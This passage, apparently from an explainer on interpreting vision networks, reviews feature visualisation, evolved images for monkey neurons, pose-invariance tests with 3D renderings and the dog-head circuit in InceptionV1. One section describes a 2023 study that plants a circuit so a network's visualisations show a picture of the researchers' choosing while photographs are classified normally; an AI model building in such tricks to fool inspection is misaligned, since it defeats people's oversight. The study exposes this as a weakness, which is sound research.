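The margins of error were three to four percentage points, so computed images were no better than photographs even at their supposed strength, showing what causes a response. People did fairly well without any reference images, presumably because covering the main object is usually a good guess.

In 2023, researchers extended the first test to 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Photographs again helped people more than computed images did. Units in newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than those in the nine-year-old InceptionV1.

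These results are evidence against using computed images alone, but few people have recommended that. *Feature Visualization* itself concludes that the method will never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" on its own. Computed images can also suggest hypotheses, as they did for the fur unit. The experiments did not test how useful the images are for this, because the volunteers could not check their ideas with further images.

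### Networks whose visualisations mislead

Another group showed in 2023 that a network's visualisations can be completely wrong. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from images computed by feature visualisation. The unit responds to photographs as before, so the network still classifies them normally. For computed images, the circuit replaces the unit's normal response with a different one, so the search ends at a picture the researchers chose.

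This sabotage requires access to the network, and the researchers concede that it may rarely be plausible. But it works only because a circuit can distinguish photographs from computed images, so they tested whether ordinary networks also process the two differently. They compared which channels in each layer became active for photographs of a class and for the image computed for that class's output unit. The two kinds of image activated largely different channels.

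This result is less damaging than it may seem, because a pencil drawing of a dog probably also activates different early channels from a photograph of one, and both can activate a dog unit. Still, it means we can't assume that a computed image activates the unit for the same reasons as a photograph.

The researchers also proved that, without a lot of prior knowledge about the network, nobody can guarantee that a visualisation is reliable. The difficulty is that two units can share the same best image and maximum activation but respond in opposite ways to every photograph. To infer how a unit responds to photographs from its peak, we need to know something else about the unit, for example that its activation differs only slightly between similar images.

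### Later methods

Newer versions of the method try to keep images closer to photographs without using a generator. One of them again treats an image as a sum of waves, but it fixes each wave's strength and changes only its phase, which determines where the peaks and troughs fall. Because the strengths are fixed, the search can't add an unnatural amount of fine detail. This version produces usable images for large modern networks, on which older versions often failed. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of the CLIP models, reports that feature visualisation was difficult to get working on the largest of them, for reasons that remain unclear.

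Researchers now apply the method to directions as well as single units. The blog post *playing with vision embeddings*, about a current image model, describes a search for images whose overall representation lines up with a chosen direction. It then checks each result against the ImageNet photographs that score highest on the same direction.

### Did the images drift towards dogs?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues that poor visualisations misled the field, himself included. He writes that weak tools made the late layers of InceptionV1 look more incoherent than they were.

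One of his examples is a group of units that he and his colleagues had taken for dog detectors, although they also received signals from a car unit. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, attributes the claimed mistake to ImageNet having far more dogs than cars. Once a search had produced something slightly dog-like, it got stuck in a "basin" of dog images, so the final images all showed dogs and hid what else activated the units.

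Cammarata's team changed the penalties so that the search stayed close to the activations that real images produce. They also computed the images that suppressed each unit most, traced the connections between units and removed some of them. They concluded that the supposed dog units respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, including dogs and cars. Later units separate dogs from cars.

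The proposed mechanism is plausible because gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest or most typical one. The fur unit's case also showed that a single image can easily suggest a dog. Keeping the search close to real activations also addresses the finding that computed images take unusual paths through the network.

But dogs might also appear in the images because they activate these units most. New visualisations alone can't settle this, since they also depend on the chosen settings. According to Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research group's website, people who use the method adjust both the pixels of each image and the method itself. If they keep adjusting the method until the images make sense, the images may partly reflect what they expected to find. A better test would compare how the units respond to the same dogs and cars seen from the front and in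 profile. If Cammarata is right, the direction an object faces should affect their responses more than whether it is a dog.

He also reports that 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret in a version of the network with an improved architecture, whereas almost none were when he first studied InceptionV1. Because the architecture and the tools both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the better visualisations contributed. But if the search does drift towards dogs, the computed image for the dog-head unit is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2020.

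### Evolving images for monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have adapted the method to living brains, searching by trial and error because they can't compute a gradient for a real neuron. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, showed generated images to awake macaques while recording from the inferotemporal cortex. A genetic algorithm used the neuron's firing to choose which images to keep, combine and alter for the next round. The evolved images made neurons fire more than large numbers of photographs did. Neurons also tended to respond more strongly to new pictures that more closely resembled their evolved images.

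Some of the evolved images looked like faces or familiar objects, but others were blurry shapes open to interpretation. Yong (2019), a science journalist, warned that interpreting them could be like taking a Rorschach test, in which people see what they want to see in an inkblot. He reports that the team used a separate algorithm to check that the images they saw as face-like were closer to faces than other photographs were. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated the search method on artificial units because they could not have run as many experiments on real neurons.

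The generator strongly affects how an evolved image looks, so Wang and Ponce used two generators for each recording site in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026). DeePSim produces textures and shapes that rarely form whole objects. BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet, almost always produces realistic objects.

In each session, both generators started from 30 images. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and the site's firing between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared became its score. The search algorithm then proposed new images based on the scores. A search succeeded if the firing rate ended up clearly higher than in the first rounds. The 154 sessions covered three areas, from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, through V4 to the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT):

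| Area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In one PIT recording, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. The neurons fired about equally for both, which suggests that they responded to something the images shared, such as the curved edge that formed the bird's neck. Someone who had seen only the second image might have called this a bird site. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), Binxu Wang, a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be a trap.

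Wang and Ponce conclude that many PIT neurons respond to local features found in many objects, rather than to whole objects. The average results weakly support this. They estimated which parts of the images mattered to each site, and the median correlation between these parts was 0.13 for a site's two evolved images and almost zero for images from different sites. Overall similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small enough that some sites could still respond to several unrelated things.

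The timing of responses also complicates the labels. In PIT, textures evoked more firing up to about 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and objects evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. A neuron may therefore respond to simple features first and to something more like an object shortly afterwards. This doesn't happen in InceptionV1, where each unit produces a single response per image.

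When Wang and Ponce ran the same searches on artificial networks, textures activated the units more than objects did in every layer, including the output layer. So an image can activate an output unit very strongly without looking much like the object the unit stands for. The texture generator can produce a wider range of images, which may explain part of its advantage, but it had no overall advantage with PIT neurons.

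### Beyond the strongest response

Evolved images have the same main weakness as computed ones, which is that they only show how a neuron responds at or near its peak. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, therefore started from each neuron's best image and measured how the neuron's firing changed in the surrounding space of images. Firing fell smoothly away from the peak, in a bell shape.

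In their later study, Wang and Ponce repeated this with the object generator. They changed the final image step by step along 10 to 20 directions and recorded the firing at each step. After searches that had raised the firing rate a lot, 52% of the curves with a clear effect were bell-shaped, and 12% rose or fell steadily. After less successful searches, the proportions were 25% and 36%. A steady slope may therefore mean only that the search stopped before it reached the peak. Likewise, an artificial unit that seems to respond ever more strongly to one property may have a preferred value just outside the tested range.

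Other researchers have begun to design images for particular levels of response, not only the maximum. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes sets of images meant to drive a monkey's neuron to each of 11 firing rates, some within its normal range and some far beyond it. Models that predicted brain activity about equally well differed in how precisely their images controlled the neurons.

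## What do synthetic renderings add to photographs?

A rendering lets a researcher turn an object while everything else in the picture stays the same. Collections of dog photographs rarely allow this, because pose, background, lighting and breed vary together. Suppose people mostly photograph pugs face-on in living rooms and greyhounds from the side on grass. If a unit responds less to profiles, the cause could be the angle, the breed or the grass. A unit that responds strongly to thousands of dog photographs may still not be invariant to pose, because few photographs show a dog's head from behind.

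Researchers can take controlled photographs by putting objects on a turntable, but this is slow and expensive. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, used 3D models from online collections instead. These cover many more styles of object, and a program can render them from any angle and in any light.

### From a 3D model to a tuning curve

A test of a supposed dog-head unit could work as follows:

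1. Choose 3D models of several breeds of dog, and of near misses such as foxes, wolves and cats.
2. Render each model at many values of yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tilting up or down), size and background.
3. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation.
4. Draw tuning curves, which plot the activation against one property while the others stay fixed.

Rendering each 3D model at 24 yaw angles, 5 pitches and 3 sizes, on 4 backgrounds, takes 1,440 images. A flat response curve indicates invariance but not selectivity, so the curves for similar objects matter just as much.

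A strict criterion for pose invariance combines the two by applying the localist test to every pose:

min a(target, pose) > max a(non-target, pose)

Suppose a unit responds to a dog's head like this:

| Yaw | 0° (facing the camera) | 45° | 90° (profile) | 135° | 180° (from behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

A fox's head activates the same unit at up to 7. The lowest activation for the dog is 1, which is below the fox's highest, so the unit fails. Between 0° and 90° the lowest activation for the dog is 8, so the unit passes only for the front half of the range. If the dog's activation falls evenly from 90° to 135°, it drops below 7 at 99°, and renderings at finer steps would show whether it does. Photographs taken mostly from the front would give an average activation of about 9 and hide the failure.

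Some poses hide an object's shape, so no unit could reasonably be expected to detect the object from them. A painting seen exactly edge-on, for example, is just a line. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) call such views accidental in *Not all Views are Created Equal*. They tested CLIP on renderings of household objects at 5-degree steps. CLIP's top five labels included the correct one for 69% of ordinary views, 43% of uncommon ones and 3% of accidental ones. A reasonable version of the strict criterion would therefore include only poses from which people can still recognise the object. A dog's head from behind probably qualifies, since the ears and fur remain visible.

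### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues list synthetic images and tuning curves among seven kinds of evidence for what a unit detects. The most complete example for single units is a 2020 study of ten curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Curves are much easier to draw than objects such as dogs, so the researchers could vary them in almost any way.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one unit showed clocks, so from photographs alone it could have been mistaken for a clock detector. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images that activated the unit strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve, but strong activations were rare. Across all activation levels, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. Many of the other images contained faint curves that he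 had missed.

The researchers then rotated photographs that activated a unit. The unit's activation fell in a bell-shaped curve on either side of its preferred orientation, and as it fell, the unit for the next orientation became more active. Each unit therefore responds to a narrow range of orientations, and together the units cover nearly all of them.

Next, they drew curves from scratch, with many combinations of orientation and curvature. Some of these plain drawings activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The units also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges at the right orientation.

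That last result raised the possibility that the units detect any edge at a certain angle. To test this, the researchers drew corners as near misses for curves. A corner activated a unit somewhat when either of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and more when the whole corner roughly matched it. When they rounded the corner into an arc in several steps, the maximum activation rose with each step. The units respond best to curves, but near misses also activate them, so they would probably fail a strict test against every other shape.

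The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A single narrow dip is enough to fail the strict criterion, and a smooth tuning curve drawn through five test points can't rule one out.

### Measuring invariance to viewpoint

Goodfellow and colleagues tested units on drawn stripes and on film of natural scenes, without rendering objects. To test rotation in depth, they used the five frames before and the five after each frame that activated a unit most. In a two-layer network with built-in pooling, the average invariance score rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, the largest relative gain for any transformation they tested. With their 1% threshold, a score of 19.3 means that a unit fires for about 19% of the neighbouring frames. At 60 frames per second, those frames span a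 sixth of a second. The test therefore measures tolerance for small turns, and a unit could score well without responding to the back of an object.

Aubry and Russell rendered 2,896 models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds, each from 36 angles covering a full turn, and recorded the activations in three late layers of AlexNet. They averaged the activations for each angle over all models of a category, and for each model over all angles. This let them divide the variance in a layer into a part due to viewpoint, a part due to the object's style and a remainder that depends on the combination of the two. The table gives averages over the five categories and over separate experiments with rotation, position and size.

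| Layer of AlexNet | Viewpoint | Style | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer, after pooling | 26% | 28% | 45% |
| First fully connected layer | 19% | 40% | 40% |
| Second fully connected layer | 16% | 49% | 35% |

The effect of viewpoint shrinks in later layers but never disappears. When Aubry and Russell repeated the analysis on turntable photographs of real objects, rotation's share fell only from 35% to 30%, so the renderings may exaggerate the trend. The figures describe whole layers, so the same decline could result from every unit becoming slightly more invariant or from a few units becoming completely invariant.

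To score individual units, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, used photorealistic renderings of five car models in street scenes, with views from 0° to 90° divided into five ranges. They averaged a unit's activations for each combination of model and view and scaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Selectivity compares the preferred model with the others, using the same formula as CCMAS. Invariance is

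I = 1 − (highest average − lowest average)

where both averages are for the preferred model and each covers one range of views. Scaled in this way, the dog-head unit in the example has an invariance of 1 − (1.0 − 0.1) = 0.1 over all five angles and 1 − (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.8 over the front three. Madan and colleagues multiply selectivity by invariance and take the square root, so a unit needs both to score well. With a selectivity of 0.6, the dog-head unit would score 0.24 over all five angles and 0.69 over the front three.

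Researchers tested whether a network that had seen one car only from the front and another only from the side could recognise the first car from the side. They withheld some combinations of model and view from training, and varied how many of the others the network saw while keeping the number of training images constant. Networks trained on more combinations did better on the withheld ones, but slightly worse on new images of familiar ones. Their units' combined scores for selectivity and invariance also rose. This is consistent with the idea that selective, invariant units help a network recognise objects from unfamiliar views, but the correlation doesn't establish that the units cause the improvement. Unlike most image classifiers, the networks also had to report the viewpoint, and results on withheld combinations were better when separate networks identified the car and the viewpoint.

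### Units that treat left and right alike

A unit may respond equally to the left and right profiles of a head without responding equally to the views in between. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, rendered 225 objects from nine angles between the two profiles. For each layer of AlexNet, they compared the activations for every pair of views and calculated an index that is high when mirrored views produce similar activations but other views don't. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer. Cells in one of the macaque face patches have the same kind of symmetry.

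Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump in two steps. Training on symmetrical objects makes the late convolutional layers respond to a mirrored picture with a mirrored grid of activations. The next layer then combines activations from across the whole grid and largely ignores their positions, so the original and mirrored grids produce nearly the same result.

One experiment used photographs of house numbers to test the role of training. A network trained on ordinary digits developed little mirror symmetry for faces. When half of the digits were mirrored, the symmetry appeared if a mirrored 7 still counted as a 7, but not if the mirrored digits counted as ten new classes, although the images were the same. The symmetry therefore depended on whether the task required the network to ignore the difference between left and right. The training images included no faces, so a unit can acquire some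 invariance for a category that it never learned to recognise.

In a further experiment, they kept only the quarter of the pixels that contributed most to such units' responses and shuffled these patches around the image. Most of the symmetry survived. The units therefore seem to respond to local details, such as a wheel, more than to the arrangement of the whole object. A unit whose tuning curve shows the same activation for both profiles of a dog might be responding to the texture of an ear, and only testing it on near misses with similar ears would reveal this. The effect appeared in all the convolutional networks they tested but not in a vision transformer, so it may depend on the architecture.

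### Familiar objects in strange poses

The best-known failure of pose invariance concerns whole networks. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly vehicles, and showed them to Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1. With each object at a random rotation, position and distance, the network classified a median of only 3.09% of the images correctly. Some of these images would be hard for any viewer, because the object was far away or partly out of the frame, but rotation alone also caused many errors. Starting from a pose that the network recognised, changing only the yaw to a random value made it fail 69% of the time, and changing only the pitch made it fail 83% of the time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, but this was the smallest found in a hundred attempts, so most rotations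 of that size may be harmless.

These results don't directly measure how any one unit behaves. A network misclassifies a fire truck when another output unit has a higher activation than the fire-truck unit, whose own activation might have changed very little. The strict criterion compares one unit's activations across images, so testing it requires a separate measurement.

After Alcorn and colleagues gave AlexNet extra training on renderings of the 30 objects in strange poses, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but for other objects from the same classes it fell only to 89.2%. A test of a dog-head unit therefore needs several 3D dogs, since a unit that responds to one dog in many poses may not do so for another. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) adds that collecting enough photographs of unusual poses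 to train the largest networks would be very difficult.

### Where the failures stand now

Newer networks are much better at recognising rotated objects. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), EfficientNet, a classifier trained on 300 million additional images, failed on 14.5% of random poses. Alcorn's test was different, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable.

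Ollikka and colleagues had people and networks choose between two names for each rendered object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For rotated objects, people were right 98.9% of the time, the best of five image classifiers 70.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, 97.7%. EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated images, which made the test harder for similar networks. On the rest, the best classifier was right 82% of the time. So by 2024, at least one model had almost matched people on a task that earlier networks did much worse on.

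A system that recognises rotated objects well doesn't necessarily contain a unit that responds to an object in every pose. When people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects dropped towards that of the classifiers. People also take longer to name an object the further it is rotated from upright, which suggests that the brain does extra processing instead of relying on cells that respond immediately to every pose. An artificial network could recognise an object from any angle by combining many units that each respond to a limited range of angles.

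Later studies have found remaining weaknesses, mostly in tasks that require more than naming an object:

- *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared models on marking out objects from unfamiliar angles. CLIP and three versions of a network called DINO did best, but performance still fell as the views moved further from the examples.
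- *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) asked models whether one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the rotated copies of printed letters. Models did much better with photographs than with sketches.
- In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), published in October, 12 models noticed that an object had turned 87.8% of the time. When they had to choose the rough angle from three options, they were right 40.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for people.
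- A robot-control program trained from one camera position succeeded in only 7.5% of attempts from random positions, down from about 65%. *InfiNoVA* (2026) raised this to 40.5% by adding new views to the training data.

A model can have pose-invariant units and still fail to judge angles, because a unit that responded identically to every pose would contain no information about the angle. The model needs other units for that task. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that models trained on several views of each scene match human accuracy at inferring 3D shape, without being trained on the test. The remaining weaknesses are therefore probably due at least partly to how most models are trained. None of these results includes a tuning curve for a single unit, so they don't show whether newer models have more pose-invariant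 units than InceptionV1.

### When renderings look unlike photographs

A unit may respond weakly to a rendered dog because the fur looks like plastic rather than because of the pose. Alcorn and colleagues checked for this by rendering their objects in 36 common views. Inception-v3 classified 83% of these correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. But they bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 that looked best, so Inception-v3 would probably do worse on a typical 3D model. A unit in a middle layer may also be sensitive to differences between renderings and photographs that don't affect the final label.

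Ollikka and colleagues showed each object without a background, both upright and rotated. They argue that any difference between the two must be due to rotation, since everything else is the same. This is right for the renderings, but the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs. Removing the background might impair recognition more when only the back of a dog's head is visible than when its face is. The simplest check is to compare renderings with photographs at the few poses where both exist.

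Image generators can make more realistic pictures. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a method for testing a written hypothesis about what a neuron in a monkey's visual system responds to. A language model turns the hypothesis into 15 descriptions that keep the hypothesized feature and vary details that shouldn't matter. An image generator draws them, and the researchers check whether the pictures change the neuron's activity as predicted. For a dog-head unit, the descriptions could all include a dog's head but vary the breed, place and angle.

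More realistic pictures are harder to control. The generator in that study couldn't produce a pattern at a chosen orientation, so the researchers had to rotate the finished pictures through a full circle. Rotating a flat picture can't show the back of a head, and prompting a generator for the same dog from behind may also change the dog's coat or the room. Several properties then vary at once, which is also the problem with photographs.

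*Beyond Pixels* (2025) keeps the control by applying feature visualisation to a 3D scene. Its algorithm adjusts an object's shape, the lighting and the camera, rather than pixels, to make a model of a monkey neuron respond strongly. Researchers can then turn the resulting 3D object and measure how much of the response remains. They could do the same with a dog-head unit, starting from the shape that activates it most instead of a ready-made 3D dog.

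## How does an image network recognise a dog head from any angle?

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head unit in InceptionV1 that they call pose-invariant. They trace how the network builds it from units that each respond to dogs facing in one direction, but they published much less about how the dog-head unit responds to pictures.

### The published evidence

The computed image for this unit combines parts of dog heads in an arrangement no real head could have, and the photographs that strongly activate the unit show dog heads. Olah and colleagues consider these two findings together quite a strong argument that the unit detects dog heads. They add that a 3D model can generate pictures of a dog's head from different angles, and they describe the connections that lead to the unit.

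The same researchers tested the curve detectors far more thoroughly. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial curve units with hand-set weights, whose activations approximate those of the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations.

| Kind of evidence | Curve detectors | Dog-head unit in *Zoom In* |
|---|---|---|
| Computed image | yes | yes |
| Photographs | over 800, sorted by hand across activation levels | a selection, without counts |
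| Synthetic images | activations for many orientations and curvatures | a 3D dog head, without stated measurements |
| Connections from earlier units | yes | yes, over four layers |
| Copy with hand-set weights | yes | no |

The text of *Zoom In* gives no tuning curve, hit rate or false-alarm rate for the dog-head unit, so we can't tell whether it would pass the strict criterion for pose invariance. A rough measurement would be easy with ImageNet's validation set, which has 6,000 pictures of dogs (50 for each of 120 breeds) and 44,000 of everything else, although some of the dog pictures won't show the head clearly.

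Olah and colleagues also planned a later article that would analyse the circuit in depth and test their explanation by editing the weights. Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, lists nine articles in the series, none of them about the dog-head circuit. The slides for Olah's talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* report a related result, that removing a unit for right-facing heads with necks makes the network misclassify animals that face right. The slides give no figures and don't mention animals that face left. If the network misclassified those just as often, the result would show only that the unit matters for animals in general.

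### From parts to a head

Earlier units in the circuit respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Some are sensitive to direction, so one unit responds to snouts pointing left and another to snouts pointing right. These direction-sensitive units activate units for heads facing the same way.

The network keeps these two pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, separate over three layers. At each layer, negative weights connect each pathway to the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. For example, evidence for a left-facing head lowers the activation of the units for right-facing heads.

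Position also matters, because every connection is a convolutional filter with a separate weight for each relative position. For example, some units respond to a head with a neck. A left-facing head activates the unit for left-facing dogs only if it is on the left, where the dog's head would be.

Finally, later units receive positive input from both pathways, so they respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". A left-facing head extends to the right of its snout, and a right-facing head extends to the left. The later units' positive weights for the two kinds of head extend from the centre in different directions to match, so the snout can fall at the same point either way.

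The symmetry is visible in the weights themselves. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, report that mirrored pairs of units are common in the middle layers of InceptionV1. If T(a) is the mirrored partner of unit a, the weights approximately follow the rule

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where the filter on one side is the mirror image of the filter on the other. Suppose the left-snout unit has a weight of 0.8 to the left-head unit and −0.5 to the right-head unit. The right-snout unit should then have a weight of 0.8 to the right-head unit and −0.5 to the left-head unit. The final dog-head unit is its own partner, so its filter for right-facing heads should be a flipped copy of its filter for left-facing heads. The article's diagram of the circuit shows this flip.

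Mirrored pairs probably form because flipping a photograph of a husky doesn't change its label. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that if a network's overall function respects a symmetry, then some choice of weights computes the same function with layers that each respect it too. The proof assumes that the function largely determines the weights and that the symmetry is exact. A classifier trained on photographs is only approximately symmetric, so the theorem makes the mirrored pathways less surprising but doesn't fully explain them.

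In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found a similar circuit with a different method. He trained a second network to rewrite each layer's activations as 32 active items from a large learned dictionary. He then removed the activations most closely related to one item and looked for the item in the next layer that changed most. Items for left-facing and right-facing animals both led to an item for animal faces one layer later, which led to items for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs.

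This supports the idea of a union over cases, but it is only one example. Bozoukov also describes the middle item inconsistently, once as animal faces and once as animals near the bottom of the picture. Each item is a direction in the layer, so the detector that combines the two cases needn't be a single unit.

### A toy version

Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position and r the evidence for a right-facing one. Each pathway subtracts the evidence for the other, and the final unit adds them up:

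y = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

Only one of the two terms can be above zero, so y is the absolute difference between l and r. The table compares this unit with one that accepts dog parts in any arrangement and one that takes the stronger evidence.

| Evidence (l, r) | Pathways that inhibit each other | Any jumble: l + r | Stronger evidence: max(l, r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
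| (5, 2) | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All three units respond identically to a clear profile. They differ when one position contains evidence for both directions. This seldom happens with real profiles, so profile photographs are a poor way to tell the units apart. The first unit behaves somewhat like the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Olah and colleagues note this property in the real circuit.

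However, the toy unit isn't pose-invariant, because it would miss a dog that faces the camera. Such a dog provides about equal evidence for left and right, so the unit's activation would be close to zero.

The real network could avoid this by having weaker inhibition than excitation. If each pathway subtracts only half of the other's evidence, an input of (5, 5) gives 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, the same as a clear profile. Olah and colleagues also mention more direct connections, through which parts of heads influence the later units without going through either pathway. A frontal face could activate the dog-head unit through these connections.

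But the direct connections also weaken the claim that the network has learned something more sophisticated than a jumble of parts, because they could transmit such a jumble. We could find out how much each route contributes by measuring the unit's activation with one of them switched off.

### Is the unit detecting heads, parts or texture?

Olah and colleagues were surprised to find separate pathways, because the network could have become invariant more easily by ignoring where the eyes, fur and snout are. Three experiments could tell the two designs apart:

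- **Rearrange the parts.** Cut a rendered head into eyes, ears and snout and move them around. A jumble unit should respond about as strongly as before, while a unit that depends on the arrangement should respond much less.
- **Superimpose two heads.** Blend a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same position. A jumble unit should respond more than it does to either head alone. If the pathways inhibit each other strongly, the activation should fall.
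- **Switch off one pathway.** Without the left-facing pathway, the dog-head unit should stop responding to left-facing heads but still respond to right-facing ones. If it uses mostly the direct connections, little should change.

The experiments matter because there is good evidence that image networks can classify pictures well without recognising whole objects. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet usually classified a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant. In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a classifier that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With patches 33 pixels wide, its five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with about 90% for a single run of InceptionV1.

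A dog's head that fills the picture doesn't fit into a 33-pixel patch. A network can therefore achieve almost all of InceptionV1's accuracy without any unit that responds to a whole head, so InceptionV1's success at naming breeds isn't evidence that it has one.

These results don't show that InceptionV1 works like the patch classifier, though. Geirhos and colleagues found that the same type of network relied much more on shape after training on pictures with altered textures, so the preference for texture depends on the training data. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a newer network, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, chose shape over texture 87% of the time when the two conflicted.

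Olah and colleagues argue that the debate lacks clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. In his slides, Olah asks whether a middle-layer unit (he doesn't say whether it is the one in *Zoom In*) responds to dog heads, to snouts or to a kind of fur found only on heads. He answers that its computed image contains eyes, a snout and fur in an overall arrangement, which suggests that the unit responds to heads.

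This is reasonable evidence against a pure fur detector. It is weaker evidence against a jumble detector, because the image that most strongly activates a unit doesn't show how much the response would drop if the parts moved. The impossible geometry in the image for the *Zoom In* unit doesn't help either, because both a jumble unit and a convolutional unit that detects several views, each at a different position, would produce such an image.

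The shuffling experiment on AlexNet from the previous section is the closest thing to the rearrangement test, and it favours the sceptics. When Farzmahdi and colleagues shuffled the most important patches of each picture, the units kept most of their mirror symmetry. In individual example units, removing only those patches destroyed the symmetry.

However, the AlexNet units are in a fully connected layer that largely ignores position. The InceptionV1 circuit is in the middle convolutional layers, where filters can easily represent the arrangement of parts, and Olah and colleagues found filters that do. The shuffling experiment also measured how symmetric the responses were across views, and that symmetry could remain even if the activations became weaker. Given the texture objection, a dog-head unit might be a parts detector, but the weights suggest that this one also uses arrangement. Nobody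 has published the size of that effect.

### Pooling over stored views

Neuroscientists proposed a similar mechanism long before anyone traced one in InceptionV1. In their models, as in the three-stage explanation of macaque face cells, a later unit combines the outputs of units that each respond to one view. The idea extends Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that some cells respond to a bar at any of several positions because they combine the outputs of cells that each respond to a bar at one position.

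Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2015), in *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex*, write the pooled response to an image I as

C(I) = maxᵢ ⟨I, gᵢt⟩

Here t is a stored picture, gᵢt is the same picture after a change such as a rotation, and the angle brackets denote the similarity between two pictures. Suppose a head's similarity to the stored left, front and right views is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, giving a pooled response of 0.9. If the head turns and the similarities become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, a different unit responds most strongly, but the pooled response is still 0.9.

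The model also works for new faces, but its invariance to head angle is only approximate. In *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016) describe a new face by its similarity to a set of stored people, each seen from many angles. They tested the model on 600 pairs of pictures, half of which showed the same person twice. Accuracy fell as the range of head angles widened.

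The final step of the InceptionV1 circuit is a small version of such a pool, with two stored cases. These cases also inhibit each other, which ordinary pooling doesn't require. The modellers chose the pooling, whereas InceptionV1 learned its pathways through training on class labels.

A network can also respond equally to both profiles without separate left and right pathways. In the 2016 model, units learn from a face that turns from one profile to the other. Under one learning rule, their weights converge on patterns that are either symmetric or antisymmetric about the vertical midline. An antisymmetric pattern gives, say, 3 for the left profile and −3 for the right, and squaring makes both 9, so a single unit responds equally to both.

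A third mechanism is the one in AlexNet, where a mirrored picture produces a mirrored grid of activations. If f is the convolutional part of the network, g mirrors a picture or a grid, and h averages over all positions, then

h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))

because an average doesn't depend on the order of the positions. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced AlexNet's first fully connected layer with a plain average, they found very similar levels of mirror symmetry.

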